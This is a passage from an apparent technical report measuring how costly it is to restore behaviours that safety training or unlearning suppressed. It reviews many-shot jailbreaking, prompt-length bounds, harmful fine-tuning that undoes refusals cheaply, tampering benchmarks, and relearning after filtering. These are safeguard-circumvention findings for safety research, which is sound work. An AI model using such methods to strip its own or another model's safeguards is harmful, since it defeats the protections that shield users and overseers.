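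Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied three tasks (school math, English-to-French translation and following formatting instructions) using models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. After pretraining alone, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly relied on prompts, and if this one did too, the script took up 3,704 of those bits and the compressed prompt about 650. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, a program roughly 275 times as long for six more percentage points. This is another reason to state the threshold with every cost.

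Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from different stages of training. With random weights, the best program they found for Olmo3 7B solved 1.1% of the math problems. The pretrained checkpoint reached 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits. The post-trained checkpoint came close to its best score with only 10,000 bits. Pretraining made good performance possible, and post-training made it reachable with a much shorter program. Part of this drop in program length may have occurred because the developers included training data for the math and instruction tasks in post-training. The researchers ran two further tasks to separate this effect from the general effect of post-training.

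Developers want their models to do all of these tasks well. The experiments do not test the measure on behaviors that developers have trained away, so using it there is an extension. Safety training is supposed to push complexity in the opposite direction, so that producing insults takes a longer program than before.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ). They suggest using it in safety, since publishing the weights does not make a dangerous task easier if this quantity is low. It is a sensible measure of what a release adds, but it would be a poor measure of removal, because it compares having the model with having no model. A model that has never produced an insult can still write English, which is most of what a program needs to produce insults, so by this measure it would contain a great deal of information about insulting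 people. The savings ratio avoids this problem by using a comparison model that can also write English.

### An example in bits

Suppose three people each bring back the insults. One writes a 50-token prompt, another fine-tunes the model on ten 200-token dialogues, and the third adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to its activations. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

| Intervention | Calculation | Bits |
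| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 50 tokens × log₂ 128,000 (about 17 bits) | about 850 |
| Examples | 10 × 200 tokens × 2 bits | 4,000 |
| Activation vector | 4,096 numbers × 16 bits | 65,536 |

The calculation for the prompt treats every token as equally likely, while the one for the examples assumes that the model predicts them well, at 2 bits a token. At that rate, the prompt would take only 100 bits. If every token were equally likely, the examples would take about 34,000 bits. Each program's length must also include its script. With the script sizes that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report, the prompt program comes to about 4,550 bits and the fine-tuning program to about 6,800, which narrows the gap between them considerably.

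Suppression can also increase the number of bits needed to encode text, because a model trained against insults gives them a low probability. In the Korean experiment, which is an extreme case, encoding each Korean token with the model unlearned with GradDiff would take about 50 bits, compared with about 18 if all tokens were treated as equally likely. A well-designed program would ignore such a model's predictions and treat all tokens as equally likely.

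Each figure in the table is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a program of that length works but a shorter one might work too. Perhaps 12 of the 50 prompt tokens would be enough, or three of the ten dialogues. The vector might work just as well at 4 bits per number, which would cut it to 16,384 bits. If the vector is the difference between the model's activations on a rude text and on a polite one, a program could instead store the two texts and compute the vector from them.

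Published bounds can be very loose. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that, for the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, math performance after pretraining leveled off only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, roughly the size of a complete copy of the model's weights. They put the compressed training data at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the same training should get the same result with less than a thousandth as many bits.

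No general method can replace these bounds with the exact minimum. Proving that 850 bits is the minimum would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones, so task complexity is uncomputable, like the Kolmogorov complexity it generalizes (the length of the shortest program that prints a given text). Restricting the class of programs can avoid this problem in principle. For example, a tester could score every 50-token prompt on a fixed set of essays, but there are about 10²⁵⁵ such prompts, too many to test in practice.

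Donoway and colleagues propose a different quantity, excess description length, which can be computed from training records. It is the total number of bits needed to encode the training answers, each measured when it is first used in training, minus the number the final model would need to encode the same number of new answers. Suppose the ten dialogues took 2 bits a token during training, and the final model still needs 1.8 bits a token for new dialogues of the same kind. Of the 4,000 bits, 3,600 then encode the unpredictable wording of particular dialogues, and only 400 reflect what the model learned about insulting people in general. Donoway and colleagues intend the measure to help distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. However, it describes one training run and does not give the minimum information needed to restore the behavior.

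### What a count of bits leaves out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, not the work of producing it. A short program can be very hard to find. For example, a secret three-token password takes up only 51 bits, but someone guessing at random would face about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show how much work it can take to find a very small change to a real model. They raised the math score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. They found those numbers by reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems, with three passes and four attempts at each problem per pass, or about 90,000 attempted solutions in one run. They also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached only 83%.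 The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because the model scored 88.2% on these problems before this training in another of the paper's evaluations, but finding the 26 bytes took a long search in either case.

The length in bits also doesn't include the computation needed to run the program. A prompt adds a little computation to each reply, whereas a program that stores examples has to fine-tune the model before the model can produce its first insult. A short program might even avoid storing a long file by rerunning the whole search, which would take weeks of computation.

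Length also doesn't reflect the access an intervention needs. Anyone who can send the model text can use the 850-bit prompt, but using the activation vector, even if it were compressed to 100 bits, requires either running the weights oneself or having the company offer a way to change activations.

### Comparing costs in different units

An evaluator can keep all this information by reporting a separate cost for each kind of intervention, but then some models can't be ranked against each other. Here are three imaginary versions of the insulting model, with the activation change given as a share of the activation vector's normal length.

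| Version | Prompt tokens | Fine-tuning examples | Activation change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| B | 900 | 100 | 0.3 |
| C | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.9 |

Version C has a higher restoration cost than A or B in every column, so its training changed it more thoroughly. A and B can't be ranked this way, because B is much harder to restore by prompting but much easier by fine-tuning. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't. A weighted sum would rank every pair, but someone would have to choose how many prompt tokens equal one fine-tuning example. Converting everything into money also sets an exchange rate, based on the prices a particular attacker faces.

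The relevant columns depend on how people can access the model. If a company offers it only through a chat window, only the prompt column matters, and B is better protected than A. If the company publishes the weights, all three columns matter, and A and B are again unranked. Adding a relevant column can remove a ranking, but it cannot create one between two models that the existing columns leave unranked.

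The rankings are also provisional, because the costs behind them are only upper bounds. Version C's cost of 1,500 prompt tokens is the length of the shortest working prompt found so far. If someone finds a 30-token prompt that works, C will no longer rank above either of the others.

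## Cost in prompt length and in-context examples

Wolf and colleagues prove an upper bound on the prompt length needed to elicit a behavior, without searching for working prompts. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, starts from the mixture described earlier, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where α is the share of the ill-behaved component P₋ before any prompt. They use α and one other number to calculate how many sentences are enough for that component to dominate the mixture.

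### How sentences add up

The mixture covers whole texts. It is as if the model picked one of two authors before the first word, the ill-behaved one with probability α, and let that author write everything. A prompt is then evidence about which author is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the ill-behaved author after a prompt s are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose that each sentence of the prompt is e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. Then n sentences multiply the odds by e^(βn), and the two authors are equally likely when

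n = ln((1 − α)/α)/β ≈ ln(1/α)/β.

β measures how distinguishable the two components are. If β is 0.5, each insulting sentence multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The odds are then even after about 28 sentences if α is one in a million, and after about 55 if α is one in a trillion.

Under these assumptions, making a behavior a million times rarer adds about 28 sentences, or roughly one page, to the prompt needed to restore it, however rare the behavior was before. With the same change, an ordinary user who used to get one insult a day would wait about 2,700 years for the next.

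The switch is also abrupt. With α at one in a million, the ill-behaved author's share is 0.015% after 10 sentences, 2% after 20, 55% after 28 and 98% after 36, so a tester who stopped at 20 sentences would have seen very little of the behavior.

Ordinary testing gives only weak evidence about how long a prompt must be to restore a behavior. If the ill-behaved author always insults people, ten thousand clean conversations rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of α above about 3 in 10,000. A model with that α would reach even odds after 16 sentences. The developer would need about three million clean conversations to show that reaching even odds takes at least 28 sentences.

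### The theorem

The full theorem allows the strength of the evidence to vary from sentence to sentence, but it has three conditions. First, the model must be a mixture in which α is above zero. Second, on a scale from −1 for the worst sentences to +1 for the best, the next sentence from P₋ must average at most some fixed negative number γ after every possible prompt. Third, however many sentences P₋ has already generated, the log-likelihood ratio for its next sentence must favor P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average.

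Given these conditions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. With α at one in a million, β at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, that is about 35 sentences. In the terms of this report, the theorem puts an upper bound on a restoration cost, with prompts as the intervention class, sentences as the resource and γ + ε as the threshold.

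The proof has two steps. Because each sentence from P₋ adds more than β to the logarithm on average, a text of n sentences adds more than βn on average, and at least one text must do as well as the average. That text is the prompt. Wolf and colleagues then show that the model's average score after a prompt s differs from that of P₋ by at most

2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s),

which is smaller than ε at the stated length.

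They also calculate how much some common defenses add to the required prompt length. If the developer samples k replies and shows the user only the best one, the prompt has to grow by ln(k)/β sentences, or about nine for 100 replies at a β of 0.5. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a standing instruction to behave well lengthens the prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more in total than in a single prompt.

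Wolf and colleagues estimated realistic values of α and β using the Llama family of open-weight models. Nobody can extract P₋ from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. For behaviors such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30, or an α between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20, far above the 0.5 in the example. For disagreeableness in Llama 2 13B chat, the fitted values predicted a switch after about three sentences, and the replies turned disagreeable at about that point. An instruction to behave well delayed the switch by about one sentence.

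The estimated β for the base model was about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training may lower α while raising β, because a polite assistant makes rude text stand out more. If, for example, training lowered α from one in a thousand to one in a trillion and raised β from 1 to 5, the number of sentences needed to restore the behavior would fall from 6.9 to 5.5, even though the behavior had become a billion times rarer. In the experiment, however, restoring the behavior still took fewer sentences in the base model than in the assistant.

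### Strings that are merely possible

The last step in a language model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which never gives exactly zero, so every string has a positive probability. Even a model that assigned equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens would produce any particular ten-token insult about once in 10⁵¹ attempts.

The theorem requires more than that the behavior have a positive probability. The paper's abstract suggests that a positive probability is enough, since it claims the result for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". If that were enough, the theorem would apply to every behavior of every model, including models that had never learned the behavior.

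A model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence an insult with probability 1% produces a run of n insults with probability 0.01ⁿ, which is always positive. If the model contained a component that always insults people, that component's weight α could be at most 0.01ⁿ for every n, so α must be zero if texts can be arbitrarily long. The theorem therefore does not apply, and no prompt raises the rate of insults above 1%.

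As this example shows, to avoid the theorem's conclusion, training would have to make insults rare both at the start of a conversation and after a page of insults, so that no persistently ill-behaved component is left. Experiments are needed to determine whether safety training does this.

### Whether real models meet the conditions

The first condition is easy to meet because any distribution can be split into two parts. The second is harder because P₋ has to stay bad even after a polite prompt or an apology. Many people in a model's training data insult someone and then calm down, and an author modeled on them might not meet this condition.

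Wolf and colleagues' own experiments show that the format of the bad text matters as well as its amount. In one experiment they used Llama 2 13B chat as a stand-in for P₊, so it had to stay polite as the bad text got longer. It stayed polite with one format but turned disagreeable within a few sentences with another. The theorem is consistent with this if the two formats favor different components. But then a single α for "disagreeableness" is too simple, and a tester who tries only one format may badly misjudge how long a prompt is needed to restore the behavior.

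The third condition requires the evidence to keep accumulating, which may fail because a well-behaved author who has already seen twenty insults can predict a twenty-first. Wolf and colleagues show that the argument still holds if the evidence from each new sentence shrinks slowly enough, in proportion to 1/n^η with η below 1. The total then grows as βn^(1−η) instead of βn. But extra suppression no longer adds a fixed amount to the required prompt length, as the case of η = 0.5 shows.

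| α before any prompt | Sentences to even odds, total evidence 0.5n | Sentences to even odds, total evidence 0.5√n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 28 | about 760 |
| 10⁻¹² | 55 | about 3,050 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 83 | about 6,870 |

In the last column, the second millionfold reduction adds about 2,290 sentences and the third adds about 3,800. If the evidence shrank faster than 1/n, its total would be bounded, and a small enough α would keep the model polite after prompts of any length.

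A prompt may also fill the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, before it restores the behavior. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 6,400 sentences of 20 tokens. If every sentence adds the same amount of evidence, α would have to be below about 10⁻¹³⁹⁰ for the window to be too short. If the total evidence grows as 0.5√n over n sentences, an α below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ would be enough. Whether the window's limit matters therefore depends on how quickly the evidence from each new sentence fades. A company can also set a shorter limit on prompts, which Wolf and colleagues mention as a possible safeguard.

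*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) derives lower bounds on error when the permitted prompts cannot induce some tasks, or when the provider rewrites prompts in a way that loses information. The results are not specific to suppressed behaviors, but a suppressed behavior in such a case could have an infinite prompt cost.

### Measurements with in-context examples

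An in-context example demonstrates a behavior inside the prompt, and the model's later replies tend to follow it. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) made this a safety concern by showing that many examples can bring back behaviors that post-training had suppressed. It described the effect with a power law, Cn^(−a) + K, where n is the number of examples and C, a and K are fitted constants.

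Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) later replicated the effect and examined the shape of the curve in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used sets of a thousand yes-or-no questions about what a given persona would say, with personas including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. With more examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct changed slowly at first, then quickly, and leveled off within 128 examples. They also tested two other models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

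Their model of the curve has the same form as the argument about two authors, with shrinking evidence:

log odds after N examples = b + gN^(1−η),

where b is the log odds before any examples and g is the strength of the evidence. The odds are even at N = (−b/g)^(1/(1−η)). When Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants and also varied the model's activations, the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The equation describes average behavior better than individual replies, however, and they fitted its constants separately for each behavior. It can predict how a known behavior responds to changed conditions, but it cannot give the restoration cost of a behavior that nobody has measured.

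*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that each example adds the same amount of evidence. In its law, n examples add Kn ln(p/q) to the log odds, where p is the probability of a typical example under the demonstrated behavior, q is its probability under the alternative, and K measures how much the model learns from each example. K ln(p/q) therefore corresponds to β.

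Arora and colleagues tested this law on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its average error, as a share of the average probability, was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and they do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. The fits also don't establish whether each additional example provides less evidence. Curves with constant and shrinking evidence can look much alike over the lengths measured so far, but their predictions differ greatly for a behavior with an α of 10⁻¹⁸.

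A comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B supports the view that post-training mainly lowers α. Instruction tuning reduced the fitted prior for harmful answers and for three unwanted personas. With enough examples, the fitted share of the behavior still rose to its maximum in both versions.

Arora and colleagues' experiments on toy models complicate this conclusion. They trained small networks on artificial text from five sources, then trained them further on only one. A little further training lowered the prior on the other four sources but left the networks' ability to predict text from them mostly intact. More training reduced that ability too. This second effect matters because the prior affects only how many examples are needed, while p sets the level that the curve eventually reaches. If p falls far enough, no number of examples restores the behavior to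 its original level. DPO changed the networks' predictive ability more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and all the laws fitted worse as DPO went on.

Like fine-tuning, in-context examples can teach a behavior instead of recovering it. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a task in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings. The model learned the new meanings along a similar curve, even though post-training had presumably not suppressed any habit of using the labels that way. A behavior's return after 50 examples is therefore weak evidence that the old disposition survived, unless the study also measures the savings ratio, which none of these studies does. They also used models from 2024 or earlier, so their numbers may not hold for newer models with different safety training.

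### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

Researchers who study memorization have a measure that already includes a standard of comparison. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio of a text y for a model M as

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where x* is the shortest prompt after which M produces exactly y when it always chooses the likeliest next token, and the bars count tokens. They count a text from the training data as memorized if the ratio is above 1. This excludes the easy method of including the whole text in the prompt and telling the model to repeat it, since that prompt is longer than the text.

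Schwarzschild and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that made models produce texts they had never seen, including random tokens and sentences from news articles published after training. These prompts were never shorter than the texts. But Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, had memorized almost half of the famous quotations they tried, and could produce them from prompts shorter than the quotations. The existence of a prompt therefore shows very little unless the prompt is short, which shows that the weights supply most of the text.

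They also applied the ratio to models trained to forget something. In one test, they fine-tuned a small model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model no longer gave any of those answers word for word when asked the questions, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. Another test used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Nearly as many of the correct answers had a ratio above 1 as before that training, and the model could still answer questions in Russian about the books.

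An instruction in the prompt made even less difference. When instructed not to give famous quotations, Llama-2-7B-chat refused a plain request for one, but the search restored the quotation with only slightly more added tokens than it had needed without the instruction.

The search may miss the shortest prompt, so a text with a measured ratio below 1 could still be memorized. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with a different search method and found slightly longer prompts but the same pattern.

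The ratio suits fixed texts better than behaviors. A request to count from 1 to 1,000 produces thousands of tokens from a very short prompt, and Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because it is unclear whether they involve memorization. Insults are also hard to measure this way. A dozen tokens about a drill sergeant might produce one line of abuse or ten pages, so the ratio would depend mostly on how long the user let the model continue. A better standard for behaviors would be the length of the prompt that a model without the old habit needs to produce the same behavior. For texts, Schwarzschild and colleagues similarly suggest replacing the threshold of 1 with the compression achieved by another language model that has certainly never seen the text.

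## Cost in fine-tuning examples and compute

In-context examples affect a model only while they remain in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the same examples changes the weights, so the behavior returns in later conversations without a special prompt. The attacker needs both the examples and the computing power to train on them, and one requirement can be large while the other is small.

### Ten examples for under twenty cents

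An early experiment showed that a few examples and little compute can be enough to restore a model's compliance with harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Before and after the training, they gave the model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, from 1.8% to 88.8%.

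| Share of answers with the highest harm grade | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

For Llama 2, the restoration cost is at most 10 examples at a 50% threshold and at most 50 examples at an 80% threshold. The 10-example run updated the model's weights only five times.

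Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 330 other requests, so the models must have kept the ability to write those answers, and the training restored the tendency to comply. Qi and colleagues infer that safety training makes relatively surface-level changes. Adding 100 examples of safe replies to the hundred-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the final rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company can require this mixture when it runs the fine-tuning itself, but not when other people fine-tune its published weights.

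### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Researchers have since proposed dozens of defenses, and most used their own tests to evaluate them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five of these are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defenses.

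The tests cover nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one changes its activations. For each model and kind of tampering, an automated search tried 40 settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. Hossain and colleagues kept the setting that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by more than 10% of its original value. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

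Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defenses reached 0.86 to 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training data with the kind of prompt people use to get around refusals, was the most effective method on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained an adapter.

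Not all of this harmfulness is restored behavior. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so it had little suppressed behavior to restore. The list also includes base models, which have no post-training to undo.

The added defenses helped very little. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst-case score of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, versus about 0.45 for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability.

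Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on two larger models, with 30 search trials per attack. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83, respectively, for the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families. Under jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.89. They call these results preliminary, but the 70-billion-parameter model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on 64 examples.

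*TamperBench* fixes the attacker's effort and reports how harmful the model becomes, whereas restoration cost fixes the level of harm and measures the least effort needed to reach it. Two models with worst-case scores of 0.87 and 0.88 might therefore need very different numbers of examples to reach 0.74. One of the paper's experiments suggests that such differences exist. When the attacker could take at most 64 training steps with only 2% harmful data, a defense called Booster, with settings tuned against that attack, reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster had increased the effort needed for restoration, but the full-strength version of the attack still overcame every defense in that experiment, leaving scores of 0.82 or higher.

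### Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning something in the first place, though this is mainly an option for knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents likely to contain knowledge related to biological weapons. Their simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

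They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on 24,453 scientific documents twice, which took about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack throughout, while earlier defenses applied after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps. Because training ended before the knowledge was restored, 10,000 steps is a lower bound on the restoration cost for the attacks they tried.

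O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute. The benchmark that their documents came from cost more than $200,000 to create, including its test questions, and its material is fairly harmless by design. It is unknown how much an attacker would have to spend on data for a truly dangerous subject.

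Filtering also made the models more resistant to adversarial prompts, but when a prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as unfiltered ones. None of the defenses in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Filtering training data seems to work less well against tendencies than against precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or compliant. This explanation fits the results so far but remains a hypothesis.

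Filters also make mistakes. An article about medicine may teach some biology, and filtering out all such articles also removes useful knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this tradeoff by confining biology knowledge to one part of the model. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved part, and they trained the model on a sample of other articles with that part switched off. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Biology from unlabeled articles tends to end up in the reserved part too, because that part already responds to it most strongly.

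Shilov and colleagues compared this model with two models trained on filtered data and with one that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on unwanted text toward random targets. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

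| Method | Steps to regain biology | Biology tokens used | Compute equivalent of biology left before relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | not reported |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 5% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 4% |
| Localization | 350 | 92 million | 1% |

The last column expresses the loss in terms of training compute, because a difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself. Reducing a loss from 10 to 9 takes far less training than reducing it from 3 to 2. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve ℓ = αC^(−β), where ℓ is the loss on biology, C is the training compute, and α and β are constants. They then solved for compute, C = (α/ℓ)^(1/β), to find how much an ordinary model would need to reach a given loss. After localization, the model predicted biology about as well as an ordinary model trained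 with 1% of the compute.

By that measure, the localized model kept a fifth as much biology knowledge as the weakly filtered one, but it needed only 8% more steps to relearn what it had lost. A model's apparent knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how long relearning will take. The 1% figure is also an extrapolation, since the smallest model used for the curve had nearly 2% of the largest one's compute. By the same conversion, localization reduced general knowledge by the equivalent of about 5% of training compute (6% elsewhere in the paper).

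### Examples, steps, tokens and compute

These studies report their costs in different units. For a single fine-tuning run, the units are related as follows:

- steps = examples × passes ÷ examples per step
- tokens = examples × passes × tokens per example
- compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An attacker can choose the number of passes over the data and the number of examples per step, so two models can rank differently depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose the runs below are the smallest found for restoring insults in two imaginary models, with 200 tokens per example. Model A has 7 billion parameters, and the attacker makes ten passes with 50 examples per step. Model B has 1 billion parameters, and the attacker makes four passes with 200 examples per step.

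| Model | Examples | Steps | Tokens | Compute (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 20 | 200,000 | 8.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| B | 500 | 10 | 400,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Model B is harder to restore if the cost is in examples or tokens, and model A if it is in steps or compute.

The number of steps is the least informative of the four measures. The hundred-example run on Llama 2 and the relearning run after RMU both took 50 steps, but each step used ten short dialogues in the first run and about 520,000 tokens, half of them biology, in the second. The number of examples is a better measure of the work of writing or collecting data, and compute is a better measure of the hardware needed. Anyone can write the data for insults, so neither data nor compute is a serious obstacle there, but for hazardous biology the data may be much harder to obtain than the compute.

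A count in any unit also depends on how well the attacker has tuned the training. If the learning rate is too low, the weights change so little at each step that the behavior takes many steps to return, and if it is too high, training may destroy the model before the behavior returns. Restoration cost is the minimum across training settings, so a count from a single arbitrary setting may be far above it. This is one reason why claims of resistance to thousands of steps have often failed when other researchers tested them.

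The search for the most harmful setting also needs a limit on how much ability the model can lose. When Hossain and colleagues searched without one, Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

The count also depends on when the attacker stops training. Shilov and colleagues trained until the model reached a stated loss, so their step counts show when the knowledge returned. Qi and colleagues chose the number of passes in advance, so their result shows only that the behavior had returned by the end. They found that the number of passes made little difference to their hundred-example attack, so five passes may well have been more than necessary. O'Brien and colleagues stopped after two passes through their documents, so their result doesn't establish whether the knowledge would have returned after 11,000 steps or a million.

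An attacker who tries 40 fine-tuning settings must do 40 runs, so counting only the compute for the best run leaves out the other 39. This hardly matters for runs of 50 steps, but if each run takes 17 hours, the search would take about four weeks on the same two GPUs. It wouldn't require more examples, because the attacker could reuse the same data every time.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

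Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify the results of unlearning in two ways. They call forgetting catastrophic if the model also loses abilities it was supposed to keep, and reversible if brief fine-tuning brings accuracy on the forgotten material almost back to its original level. Of the four resulting classes, the ideal for a developer is irreversible forgetting that is not catastrophic. In their standard test, the fine-tuning may use no more data than the developer tried to make the model forget.

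Much of their evidence comes from Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model they trained to forget research abstracts and computer code. The table gives its accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. The random-label method trains the model on wrong answers for the texts it should forget, and the selective method changes only influential weights.

| Unlearning run | Accuracy on texts to forget | Accuracy on texts to keep |
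| --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels, lower learning rate | 78.9% → 0.1% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 0.4% → 65.3% |
| Random labels, higher learning rate | 78.9% → 0.0% → 4.3% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Selective method | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |

Two models appeared equally damaged after unlearning, but relearning fully restored one and hardly helped the other. Fine-tuning could restore the recoverable models, but prompts and in-context examples could not. In related runs, Xu and colleagues could tell recoverable and unrecoverable models apart before relearning by measuring how far their activations had moved. The average distance was about 133 for the model that never recovered, and about 12 and 10 for two that did.

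The selective method came closest to the ideal, and Xu and colleagues call its result "seemingly irreversible". In that test, however, they retrained the model only on half of the texts it was supposed to keep or on unrelated text, never on the forgotten texts. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten texts had been enough to restore performance. The selective method also lowered accuracy by nearly ten points on texts the model was supposed to keep.

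"Irreversible" here means that the behavior could not be restored within one particular budget, using one kind of data. A larger budget or better data could move a model from one class to another, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between classes are hard to define precisely. The classes are still useful for distinguishing targeted forgetting from general damage, because a restoration cost measured without an ability constraint would confuse the two.

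### Whether fine-tuning restores a behavior or teaches it

In all of these experiments, the attacker trains the model on the behavior that the developer removed, so the behavior's return may only show that the model can learn it. Xu and colleagues' results lend some support to this objection. One of their models scored 78.9% on the forgotten texts before unlearning and 83.8% after relearning. They suggest that unlearning may have sharpened features that relearning could then use, but training on the same texts that appear in the test can raise any model's score, even if the model had never seen them before.

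One way to check whether fine-tuning restores knowledge or teaches it anew is to train on some of the forgotten texts and test on the rest. If training on a tenth of the texts restores performance on all of them, the model probably did not learn the other nine tenths from that training. This inference is weaker if the texts resemble each other, since a model can learn the style of many research abstracts from a few.

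The savings ratio gives a more general answer, because the comparison model receives the same fine-tuning. After RMU, the model needed 50 steps to regain its biology knowledge, while Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered model needed 325 steps to learn it, so the ratio is about 0.15. With their strictly filtered model as the comparison, it is 0.14. The RMU model's earlier training therefore reduced the number of steps it needed by about 85%. Tuning the fine-tuning settings separately for each model might change the exact figure.

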